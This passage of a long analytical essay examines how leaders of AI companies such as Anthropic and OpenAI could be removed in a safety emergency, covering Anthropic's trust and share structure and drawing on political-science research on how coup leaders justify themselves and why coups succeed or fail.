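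The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. At least five would have to leave, so dismissing one chief executive would not end the founders' majority. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute that majority either.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that after the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Shareholders would then by default need cause to remove a director, which would make it harder for an outside investor to replace the board quickly. The board could still dismiss the chief executive.

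Anthropic's largest outside investors have almost no formal say. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. But a company can have influence without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that a supplier has ever used them to apply pressure. Still, a trust planning to remove the chief executive would want to know what those contracts allow.

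### The trust and its trustees

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, described a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board over time. The trustees now have that power. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

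The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Shareholders don't elect them, so neither the founders nor the public can ordinarily vote a trustee out. This protects the trustees if they have to do something unpopular, but it also makes them hard to replace if they stop paying attention.

The trustees are only partly independent of the founders, who helped to select the first of them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, thinks the founders' role could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must also notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they make new appointments. Stock exchange rules would usually require independent directors on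 such a committee, but Nasdaq exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on the committee, so she learns early who will join the body that oversees her brother. The notice doesn't let the founders veto an appointment, but it would give them time to object if relations broke down.

Cory Weinberg of The Information reported before the IPO that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares. Like OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, they would not lose money if removing the chief executive sank the share price.

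It is less clear whether the trustees would recognise a safety emergency. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. None of them made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. This matters less if the trustees can consult independent experts. If they rely on Anthropic's executives to explain a dangerous result, they may have trouble telling when those executives are wrong.

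Weinberg's source said that the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, who both hold seats that the trust fills. Narasimhan, at least, runs a company that needs a regulator's approval before it can sell its products. But neither the trust nor the committee has the kind of technical expertise that Kolter and Christiano bring to OpenAI's Foundation.

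### How the trust could remove the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, because its authority is to select and remove directors, as Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to stop company decisions, but that is probably true only indirectly, because the trust can keep replacing directors until it has four who will block a decision.

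Suppose Anthropic's trustees decided that the chief executive was hiding a dangerous test result. They would ask their four appointees on the board to dismiss him. If one refused, the trust could remove that director and elect a replacement. The four could then outvote the other three directors. No published account of Anthropic's rules mentions any grounds that the trust or the board would have to establish first.

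The dismissed chief executive would probably stay on the board, as Eldon Klaassen did at Allegro, because he holds one of the seats that the founders' vote controls. He would also remain one of the founders with a say over the Class F share, unless their company has a rule against it. The founders could not vote him back into his job, since Delaware shareholders can't normally choose officers. But he would still attend the board's discussions of his successor, and his sister would still chair the board. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director and would be an obvious person to take over the meeting.

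The trust also needs the votes of all four of its directors if the other three oppose a dismissal. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. The trust had still not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author loops (2026). With six directors, a vote on dismissing the chief executive could have ended three to three.

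Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would surely have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but he wouldn't have needed to break a tie, since a motion that gets only half the votes fails. The tie-break would have been more useful to him earlier, for example if the directors had split evenly over whether to hire outside investigators. He could have argued that he had no conflict because the inquiry was into a model's safety, not into him. Anthropic adopted a new charter when it went public, which may not include the tie-break. With or without it, an empty seat could still lead to a tied vote.

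Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If the trust can freely fill only three seats, it can be sure of only three votes, and whoever gives the approval could leave it one short of a majority by delaying. The requirement might produce a better director in an ordinary year, since two parties have to find the candidate acceptable, but it would be a serious flaw in an emergency. A charter could fix this by letting the trust fill the seat temporarily while the approval is pending.

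The trust would also need to know that something was wrong. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The LessWrong author supposes this was meant to let the trust respond through its directors. This is better than what OpenAI's directors had in 2023, but a duty to report a transfer is much narrower than a duty to report bad test results. Frazier could not recall seeing an explicit requirement that Anthropic's executives defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. If there is none, the directors might learn of such a release only after it happened.

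### Who can overrule the trust

A failsafe is a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders change or end the powers of a body such as the trust without its consent. Critics call it a kill switch. Shareholders could use a failsafe to reverse a removal made under an override power. If the trust had the chief executive dismissed, they could abolish the trust, elect new directors and have him reinstated within weeks.

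Older accounts put the threshold for Anthropic's failsafe at 85%, but they describe a private company with different shares, so it would be unwise to rely on the figure now. The charter that Anthropic used just before the IPO contained no such override. It allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the agreement of the trust and a supermajority (a required share of votes larger than half) of several classes of shares. The LessWrong post inferred that any failsafe must be in the agreement that set up the trust, which Anthropic had not published.

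Even if the figure is still 85%, its meaning depends on which shares count. If it means 85% of the general vote, the founders could block any attempt, because they hold 50.1% of that vote. With their support, an attempt would still need 34.9 points from the 49.9 that belong to Class A, or about 70% of the Class A votes. If it means 85% of all the shares that carry a claim on profits, Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's suppliers, could together block an attempt because they own 28% of the company, even though they have no general vote.

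In contrast to the older accounts, Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created the Class E shares, which give employees a vote on a few matters and nothing else. Popular AI describes those matters as "specified protections". Plausibly, these include the trust's powers, and the founders need the employees' votes to change them. If so, the founders could not abolish the trust by themselves.

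In a dispute over a removal, though, the employees might not be much of a check. Most of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023. Anthropic's staff might be more sympathetic to a dismissal on safety grounds, since many of them joined because of the company's stated concern with safety. But the other founders and the staff are the most likely to object to a founder's sudden removal. If Mowshowitz is right, they can also vote to overrule the body that removed the founder, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did.

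That may be reasonable, since trustees can be wrong and a company needs some way to correct them. Anthropic said that its provisions for a change in the Class T stock were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Its directors would have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained that stock. But if the founders and staff could use such a failsafe over a weekend, the trust might never get to explain why it acted. A failsafe that takes a year to use would let the trust's decision stand long enough for people to examine the evidence.

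Anthropic's trustees do not run the company, work there or sit on its board, so a chief executive cannot remove them by winning a board vote. On paper, this makes the trust stronger than OpenAI's board was in 2023. But the trust may be weaker in another respect, because others may have a lawful way to overrule it. Nobody had the legal right to reverse the decision of OpenAI's directors, who gave way only because of pressure. Anthropic's trustees may face the same pressure.

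### Companies where a founder or a parent decides

Founder control of the kind that Anthropic has adopted is common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Among all companies that went public that year, the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. This has not obviously hurt investors. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may exist only because founders of promising companies can demand better terms, and share prices are little evidence of whether anyone could stop such a founder in an emergency.

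Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, as Weinberg reported. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors. No trust or charity appoints any of them. A director who thought that Meta was about to release a dangerous model could resign, go public or try to persuade Zuckerberg not to release it.

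Musk, who asked a court to remove Altman for neglecting OpenAI's mission, is in a similar position. His rocket company, SpaceX, owns xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, it gave Musk shares with extra votes, so it would be very hard to remove him.

Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet's subsidiary Google, and his superiors can replace him without asking any independent body. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through special shares. No founder holds a majority of the votes at Microsoft. Its shareholders can replace the board, the board can dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the people who run its AI work answer to him.

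A parent company has advantages in an emergency. It has other executives who can take over the same day, and it usually controls the computers that the AI division runs on. Staff also have less reason to think that the whole company will collapse. But the parent can just as easily use these advantages to remove someone who is being too cautious. If Alphabet's management wanted a model released and the head of DeepMind refused, management could remove the head without the agreement of anyone who has a duty to the public.

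### The companies compared

If a company has published no special rule, the table gives the usual rule in company law. "None known" in the last column means no published account of the company's rules describes a clause on safety emergencies.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Who can dismiss those people? | On what grounds, and by what vote? | Does a rule name a safety emergency? |
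|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the business | The Foundation's board, which can remove every director | No grounds known; probably a majority of each board | None known for removing leaders; a Foundation committee can halt a release for safety reasons |
| Anthropic | The board | The trust, for four directors; the founders' vote, for three | No grounds known; four votes if all seven directors take part | None known |
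| Google DeepMind | Management at Google and Alphabet | Alphabet's board, and shareholders above it | No grounds needed; no independent body votes | None known |
| Meta | The board, in form | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | No grounds needed; a majority of the board | None known |
| Microsoft | The board | Shareholders | No grounds needed; a majority of the board | None known |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Probably nobody against Musk's wishes | Musk, through shares with extra votes | Depends in practice on Musk's consent | None known |

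## Why those who remove a leader claim principle

None of the leading AI companies has published a rule on removing its leaders in a safety emergency, so anyone who removes one will have to explain the decision in their own words. They will probably say they acted for safety or the company's mission. People who believe this will say it, but so will people who want the job or have fallen out with the chief executive. Coups help show how little such an explanation reveals, because political scientists have collected the reasons coup leaders gave and can compare them with what those leaders did next.

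### What coup leaders said

Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019), in *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, collected the public justifications for all 106 coups between 1975 and 2014 that succeeded by Powell and Thyne's seven-day test. They searched news archives for broadcasts, press conferences and interviews in which the people behind a coup, or a civilian leader they installed, explained why they had taken power. They excluded speeches about future policy and statements by opposition politicians who merely approved of the coup.

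They sorted the reasons into eight types, and a coup leader could give more than one:

- democracy, including human rights, the rule of law and opposition to dictatorship
- economic performance
- governance, which mostly meant corruption
- domestic instability, such as riots or civil war
- threats from abroad
- ideology, such as communism
- conflict between the government and the armed forces, for example over budgets or promotions
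- anything else, such as religion or the sudden death of a ruler

Coup leaders publicly justified their actions in 93.4% of cases. The paper gives the number of unjustified coups as 7 in one sentence and 11 in the next. The percentage matches 7. If 11 is correct, the figure falls to 89.6%, which doesn't change the argument.

Hardly any coup leaders mentioned the armed forces' own complaints, although scholars often name such complaints as the cause of coups. In Bangladesh in 1982, Lieutenant General Hussain Muhammad Ershad overthrew a president who had decided to reduce the army's authority. In Sierra Leone in 1997, soldiers overthrew a president they resented for favouring a paramilitary group. In public, the leaders of these coups gave democracy and the removal of corruption as their reasons.

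Yukawa and colleagues left out failed coups, because people whose coup fails rarely get the chance to explain themselves. Their data therefore cannot show whether claiming a principle helps a coup succeed. The data also cannot show how many coup leaders were sincere, because they record what the leaders said. Yukawa and colleagues warn that the real motives may have been different.

### Choosing a principle that the audience accepts

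The Nigerian officer Sani Abacha gave different reasons for two coups, changing them to suit the times after the Cold War ended. In 1985, when he helped to overthrow the government, he complained of economic mismanagement, a lack of public accountability and falling living standards. In 1993, when he took power himself, he spoke of laying "a very solid foundation for the growth of true democracy". Yukawa and colleagues trace both coups to power struggles among senior officers.

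Foreign governments and international organisations criticised coups far more often after the late 1980s, usually for being undemocratic. They criticised 47 of the coups in the data, 39 of them on that ground. Regional organisations, some of whose member states were led by people who had come to power in coups, criticised 28 and called only 15 undemocratic. Coup leaders increasingly said they were acting for democracy, even when they had just overthrown an elected government. Yahya Jammeh, who took power in Gambia in 1994, said the government he had removed was not truly democratic. No regime that came out of a coup before 2000 had "democratic" in its name, but six of the 21 that came out of coups from 2000 to 2014 did.

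Yukawa and colleagues acknowledge that the timing does not prove that coup leaders were responding to foreign critics. They also looked for coup leaders who said they had noticed the change. Raoul Cédras, who led the 1991 coup in Haiti, accepted that under the new world order "an elected President cannot be forced out like this". Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara said that his 1996 coup in Niger "doesn't go with the winds of these times".

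Foreign criticism declined after 2005, and the share of coup leaders who cited democracy then fell from 75% to 44.4%. In Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2014, the army gave economic reasons instead. This part of the finding is weak because there were only about nine successful coups between 2010 and 2014, so 44.4% is about four coups. Two or three more appeals to democracy would have erased the fall.

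In an AI company, the audience would be staff, investors and regulators. If the staff care about safety, someone with a grudge against the chief executive would have good reason to talk about safety. If staff and investors care more about growth, someone sincerely worried about safety might talk about honesty or competence instead. An outsider may therefore learn more from the stated reason about the company's employees than about the person who gave it.

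### Why sincere and insincere removers sound alike

A small group can carry out a coup only if many other people let it. Soldiers outside the plot have to stay in their barracks, officials have to keep working, and foreign governments have to keep lending money. Few of them gain anything when a general takes power, so the general has to offer a reason that matters to them too. Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, point out that coup leaders have to justify both their right to rule and the way they came to power, while other leaders usually have to justify only their right to rule.

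Directors who remove a chief executive depend on staff and investors in the same way. "We did not like him" would persuade few of these people, even if it were true. Directors will say that the removal protects the mission, either because they believe it or because no other reason would work.

If insincere people claim principle almost as often as sincere ones, a bystander can learn little from the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of people who remove a leader are sincere, and that 99% of the sincere ones and 93% of the insincere ones claim to act on principle. (The 93% is close to the share of coup leaders who justified themselves, but nobody knows the true rate among insincere removers.) Out of 1,000 removals, 297 sincere people and 651 insincere people would claim principle. A bystander who heard the claim should then raise their estimate of the chance that the speaker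 was sincere from 30% to about 31% (297 in 948).

A bystander would learn more from a remover who gave no principled reason. Only 3 of the sincere people would do this, compared with 49 of the insincere ones, so the bystander's belief that the remover is sincere should fall to about 6%. Sincere and insincere removers therefore both have a reason to prepare a statement of principle.

### Coups that promised democracy

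Since the words reveal so little, we can look at the results instead. Ozan Varol, a law professor, argues that some coups are "democratic coups", which overthrow a dictator and lead to free elections. Supporters of this idea say that in some dictatorships only the army is strong enough to remove the ruler. According to Yukawa and colleagues, Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell calculated that only 16.9% of coups from 1950 to 2008 were meant to replace a democratic government, and concluded that coups had helped bring about democracy throughout that period.

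Marinov and Goemans (2014) found in *Coups and Democracy* that most successful coups after the Cold War ended in 1991 were followed by competitive elections, whereas the vast majority of earlier ones led to lasting rule by those who seized power. They attribute the change to foreign pressure, because the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold competitive elections after their coups.

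An election is an imperfect measure of democracy, though. A critique on Oxford University Press's blog (2016) objected that rulers can also use elections to entrench themselves. *Are coups good for democracy?*, by Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, also casts doubt on whether coups promote democracy. It covers only coups against dictatorships, since a coup against a democracy can hardly be good for it. Before 1990, 14% of successful coups led to democracy within two years, and afterwards 40% did. Yet about half of the coups in each period (56%, then 50%) replaced one dictatorship with another. After allowing for differences between regimes, the paper found that a successful coup clearly raised the chance of a new dictatorship, but it found no statistically significant link with democracy.

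The political scientist Michael Miller reanalysed their results, and the two sides disagreed about what to compare a coup with. One method compares each dictatorship with itself before and after a coup. This accounts for military regimes having many coups and also tending to become democracies anyway. The other method compares a whole country with itself over time, which allows more comparisons but mixes different kinds of regime. Derpanopoulos and colleagues replied that each method has its advantages. In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that a coup makes change more likely both towards and away from democracy, and that the outcome depends partly on whether ordinary people mobilise.

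Coups against elected governments have a worse record. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, coined the term "promissory coup" for a coup whose leaders say they are defending democracy and promise elections as soon as possible. These made up 35% of successful coups against democracies before 1990 and 85% afterwards. Bermeo followed twelve of them, from 1990 to 2012, to see whether the leaders kept their promises.

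The coup leaders in Haiti never held elections, and the elected president returned only with a foreign intervention. Those in the other countries held elections, after five months in Honduras but more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. They or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable. In Fiji, Frank Bainimarama took power in 2006, ruled by decree for over seven years and then won the election. Bermeo found a substantial improvement in political and civil rights only in Lesotho.

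Deciding what counts as a promise requires judgement. Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* (2016) lists 13 successful coups in democracies from 1990 on and codes 11 of them as promissory, which gives the 85%. The twelfth case in the article seems to be Fiji's 2000 coup, whose leaders, according to the list, said nothing about a future regime. Scholars also disagree about Sudan's 1989 coup, when Omar al-Bashir announced "emancipation from the false democracy". Yukawa's team counts this as an appeal to democracy, but Bermeo codes it as revolutionary army rule.

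All of Bermeo's cases began with an elected government, which voters could have replaced without a coup, whereas the most hopeful cases in this debate began with a dictator whom nobody else could remove. If the same difference matters for companies, people should be more suspicious of a removal when an ordinary way of replacing the leader was available and the removers did not try it. But nobody has compiled similar data on chief executives, or on whether removing one made a company's products safer.

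### Giving something up

Someone who removes a leader insincerely can easily repeat what a sincere person would say, but will find it harder to make the same sacrifices. For example, someone who removes a chief executive in order to take over has a strong reason to refuse a ban on taking the job, while someone who only wants the danger to end has much less.

Suppose 80% of the sincere removers in the example would accept such a ban, but only 20% of the insincere ones would. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much a bystander would learn from each response.

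| What the remover does | Sincere (of 300) | Insincere (of 700) | Chance that the remover is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to act on principle | 297 | 651 | 31% |
| Makes no such claim | 3 | 49 | 6% |
| Accepts a ban on taking the job | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Refuses the ban | 60 | 560 | 10% |

Acceptance doubles the bystander's confidence that the remover is sincere, because sincere removers are four times as likely to accept as insincere ones. There is still more than a one-in-three chance that the remover is insincere. Refusal is not conclusive either, since a sincere remover may believe, perhaps correctly, that nobody else could run the company.

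The result depends heavily on how easily an insincere remover can get around the ban. After Madagascar's coup of 2009, a ban kept both the coup leader and the president he had ousted from standing in the election. Each man put up a surrogate instead, and the coup leader's surrogate won with 54% of the vote, as Bermeo recounts. If half of the insincere removers accepted the ban because they might be able to install an ally, acceptance would raise a bystander's belief that the remover is sincere to only about 41%.

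A commitment is also worth little if the person who made it controls the people who enforce it. Asiedu's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* describes how Brice Oligui Nguema, who led Gabon's 2023 coup, appointed all nine members of the Constitutional Court, which confirmed his victory in the April 2025 presidential election. In Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya kept power for over four years, far longer than his government had first promised, and then won an election with more than 86% of the vote.

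Some promises do bind the people who make them. Abdel Rahman Suwar al-Dahab, who led Sudan's 1985 coup, pledged to hand power to civilians by April 1986. Some people in his government argued against an election, but public protests were growing and he kept the pledge. In Sierra Leone, Valentine Strasser justified his 1992 coup with a promise of multiparty democracy. When he delayed, critics at home and abroad held the promise against him, and Yukawa and colleagues credit this pressure with bringing about an election. Both promises gave other people something definite to demand, though neither proves that the man who made it was sincere.

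A commitment that everyone knows about beforehand can also discourage some people from trying to remove a leader. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) explains how foreign aid may have had this effect. Once donors began to withhold aid from coup leaders who did not hold elections, anyone planning a coup had to expect an election soon after it. Plotters whose policies were more popular than the ruler's had little to fear from this. Those with less popular policies could end up worse off than before, and some presumably never tried. This would explain why there were fewer coups after 1992 and why more of them led to elections. Even so, Salou Djibo, who led Niger's 2010 coup, obtained immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before he held the election. The immunity looks self-serving, but he might have been afraid to give up power without it.

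OpenAI's directors did fairly well by this standard in 2023. None of the four who removed Altman took his job, and Sutskever put about $4 billion of his own shares at risk. This is moderately good evidence that they were not simply trying to take over. The evidence would be stronger if they had publicly ruled themselves out for the job on the first day, before anyone knew how the dispute would end. Even that would not have settled every doubt, because such a commitment covers only the gains it names, and OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Toner had acted because she favoured Anthropic. The accusations against Altman could also have been false even if the directors were sincere.

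### Leaders claim principle too

A leader facing removal needs the same bystanders as those seeking the removal, and has the same reasons to talk about principle. Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019) observe in *Coup with Adjectives* that a president in trouble has an incentive to call the opposition coup-mongers, while the opposition wants to be seen as fighting for freedom.

McCauley's testimony about the "evil coup" calls, which Piedmont Exedra reported, is an example. If what she heard was accurate, Altman and Brockman were accusing the directors of wickedness and of seizing power illegitimately. The employees' letter also appealed to principle. According to Fortune (2023), it said the removal had "undermined our mission and our company" and the directors lacked "care for our mission and employees", though McCauley thought she was defending the same mission.

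At the trial Altman described the removal as "an incredible betrayal". According to California Insider, he said that he could have made a lot of money and had a much easier life at Microsoft, but came back because he cared about the mission. He was claiming to have given something up, which deserves more weight than a bare claim of principle. But he also regained control of one of the most important companies in the world, which many people would prefer to an easier life.

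Musk and Altman each accused the other at the trial of using OpenAI's mission as a pretext. Musk presented himself as the defender of the company's original safety mission, while Altman replied that Musk had wanted profit and control, and had once wanted that control to pass to his children after his death (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

### Was it a coup?

Musk's side also used the word "coup", but differently from the reported phone calls, where it meant the board's removal of Altman. His lawsuit alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer the "coup" of 2023 and seize OpenAI's board, according to California Insider.

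Sutskever rejected the word "coup". When challenged soon after the removal, he said that people could call it that if they liked, but that the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. He also conceded that removing a leader in a back room was not entirely ideal.

Sutskever was right that the dismissal was not a coup, because it was lawful. It felt like one to many people because a small group had planned it in secret and carried it out suddenly. Marsteintredet and Malamud deliberately leave speed, secrecy and the size of the group out of their definition of a coup. They insist on illegality, since otherwise people cannot tell a coup from a lawful removal they dislike. Their main example is the 2016 impeachment and removal of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, which caused a fierce argument over whether it was a coup. They think people have come to use the word more loosely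 as real coups have become rarer.

"Coup" suggests that the directors had no right to act, which in this case was false. One could object that this definition is too legalistic for a company, because a board might follow every rule and still treat a chief executive unfairly. Employees can call such treatment unfair, hasty or badly explained.

The word used for a leader's removal can greatly affect support for it. Grewal and Kinney (2022), in *What's in a name?*, ran survey experiments in Egypt, Algeria and Tunisia that asked about the army hypothetically removing the president. Support was 15 to 50 percentage points lower when the question called this a coup. Removing a chief executive is different from removing a president, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a company's staff, but the word would probably still affect employees who had received almost no other explanation.

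People who carry out real coups know this and avoid the word "coup". *Coups and framing* (Yukawa, Hidaka and Kushima, 2020), the published version of the work on justifications, found that since the Cold War armies have tried to persuade people that their action was not a coup and the new government is not military. The tactic is older than that. According to War on the Rocks, after Syria's Ba'ath Party took power by force in March 1963, its newspaper called the event a revolutionary action.

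A denial that a removal was a coup is therefore no better evidence of motive than a claim of principle. Legality is easier to check. An employee who hears the word "coup" can ask which rule the directors broke, and a lawyer with the charter and bylaws can usually answer. At OpenAI, this would have moved the argument from Altman's and Brockman's reported accusation back to whether the directors had good reasons.

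### If everyone claims principle

Even Abacha said he was acting for democracy, so a cynic might conclude that nobody who removes a leader is sincere, and that a director who says she is acting for safety is probably lying too.

This gets the arithmetic wrong. If sincere and insincere people claim principle almost equally often, hearing the claim should barely change a bystander's opinion. In the example, the bystander's estimate of the chance that the remover was sincere rose from 30% to 31%. Universal claims of principle would be evidence of bad faith only if sincere people tended to keep quiet about their reasons, and there is no reason to think they do. Similarly, nobody concludes that all defendants are guilty because many guilty defendants plead not guilty, as innocent ones do.

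Bermeo's results give the cynic a better argument. If only one of twelve promissory coups substantially improved people's rights, it is reasonable to start with a low opinion of the next one. But that argument rests on what the leaders of coups against elected governments did after they took power. It is much less clear how much to distrust the directors of an AI company at the outset, since they usually have a legal right to remove the chief executive and often have no prospect of taking the job.

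The cynic also assumes that a person has only one motive. Sutskever could have resented how Altman ran the company and also been right that Altman misled the board. Similarly, a director who wants the chief executive's job could be right that he hid a dangerous test result. A grudge or ambition does not make a director's evidence false, but it is a reason to check that evidence with people who do not share the motive.

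## Why some removals hold and others are reversed

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, yet he was back within five days. Arthur Demoulas also returned after Market Basket's board dismissed him in 2014, but his second dismissal, in 2025, held. Political scientists face a similar puzzle in explaining why some coups last for decades and others collapse within hours.

Political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) offers the best-known explanation. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, many of them in Ghana, and on his dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000.

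### Backing the side that others will back

Most officers are not part of a coup plot. When they hear about one, they have to decide quickly whether to join, resist or stay in their barracks, without knowing what everyone else will do. The two factions seldom fight to the death because, as *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) explains, they belong to the same army and want to run the country without ruining it. For these reasons, Singh rejects both the view of Edward Luttwak, who wrote a handbook on coups, that a coup is a battle won by the faster and better organised side, and the view of other scholars that it is a violent election won by the more popular side.

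Singh therefore calls a coup a coordination game, a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). His version is based on a standard puzzle about a couple who prefer different entertainments, but would each rather give way than go out alone. Similarly, an officer who likes the president may still support the plotters if he thinks the rest of the army already has. Singh said in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that officers sometimes told him they had wanted the other side to win, but went along because they were more afraid of a civil war.

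If every officer believes a coup has succeeded, nobody resists and it does succeed, even if the belief was false at first. Plotters therefore seize television and radio stations. Singh thinks that what they broadcast matters more than the equipment, and that they should announce that they have already won rather than argue that their cause is just or ask for help.

The same method can defeat a coup. During the attempted coup in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in his military uniform to oppose it. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that this broadcast defeated the coup. Unlike a private telephone call, the broadcast created common knowledge, because any officer who saw it also knew that other officers had seen it.

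In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side portrayed them as decrepit old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

### Rank and capture

Singh sorted coups by whether their leaders came from the top of the army (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels, who command the fighting units) or the bottom (captains and below). He found that higher-ranking leaders were more likely to succeed. A general can phone other generals, and people readily believe that he is in charge.

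*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 238 successes in Singh's data, or about half of the attempts, and 197 attempts from the middle or bottom ranks. The paper's own data cover 477 coups from 1950 to 2017 and show how large the advantage of seniority can be. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers. The two groups do not match Singh's ranks exactly. Colonel Nasser of Egypt counts as an outsider in his 1952 coup but an insider in 1954, because by then he was a member of the ruling junta.

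Rank can mislead because armies are organised differently, and some have far more generals than others. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) tries to allow for these differences in a dataset of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020. Senior officers led more coups than any other group, though junior and mid-ranking officers led a substantial share and civilians led a few.

All these success rates are probably too high. *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* (Ben Hammou et al., 2025) warns that researchers rely heavily on English-language news, which often misses failed coups. Reporters are presumably more likely to miss a captain's failed coup than a general's, so the advantage of rank may be even larger than these rates suggest.

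Handbooks for plotters also recommend capturing the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, tested this advice on coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that capture was significantly associated with success. This may be partly because strong plots are better at both capturing the leader and taking power. But a leader who is still free can also tell everyone that the coup has not succeeded. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, and President Erdoğan then spoke to the nation on television through an aide's phone. Singh thought the plotters should have shown their faces, because people assume that a general who does so expects to win.

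A board can cut off a chief executive's access to the company's systems, but it cannot detain them. It should expect the chief executive to be talking to staff within the hour, as Altman and Greg Brockman reportedly were in 2023.

### Rival explanations

Sutton (2016), in his review *Seizing Power*, points out that Singh's statistical evidence rests on only two patterns: coups are more likely to succeed when high-ranking officers lead them, and more likely to succeed where earlier coups have succeeded. Either pattern could have another cause. For example, generals may win because they command more troops.

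Loyalty may also matter before coordination does. In Ghana in 1967, plotters confused senior officers about who was in charge, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* finds it odd that Singh uses this case to support his theory, and suggests that a regime's legitimacy may decide whether anyone believes the plotters' broadcast. Orbach makes a related point about Japan in 1936, where undecided officers were beginning to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rebellion. Most of the army considered him divine, so his order soon settled who would win.

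The public can also reverse a coup that seemed to have worked. In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin argue that free media make dictators more vulnerable to protest but can also protect them, because well-informed citizens may protest to bring a ruler back. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, returned to office this way in 2002 after the military forced him out.

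Singh's theory seems strongest for people with no firm loyalty to either side. It works less well where most people already trust one side much more than the other. If staff barely know the board, one well-written announcement cannot make up for that unfamiliarity.

### The bystanders in a company

Staff, investors, cloud suppliers and customers decide whether a removal holds, even though they are bystanders to it. None of them can legally reinstate a chief executive without the necessary votes, but each has a practical veto because they can make the company much less valuable to whoever controls it.

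Staff can resign, and investors can sue or refuse to provide more money. Fortune (2023) reported that some of OpenAI's investors were considering a lawsuit in November 2023. The cloud supplier whose computers the company rents to train and run its models may be able to delay new capacity or hire the company's staff. Customers can move to a competitor, often by changing little more than their software.

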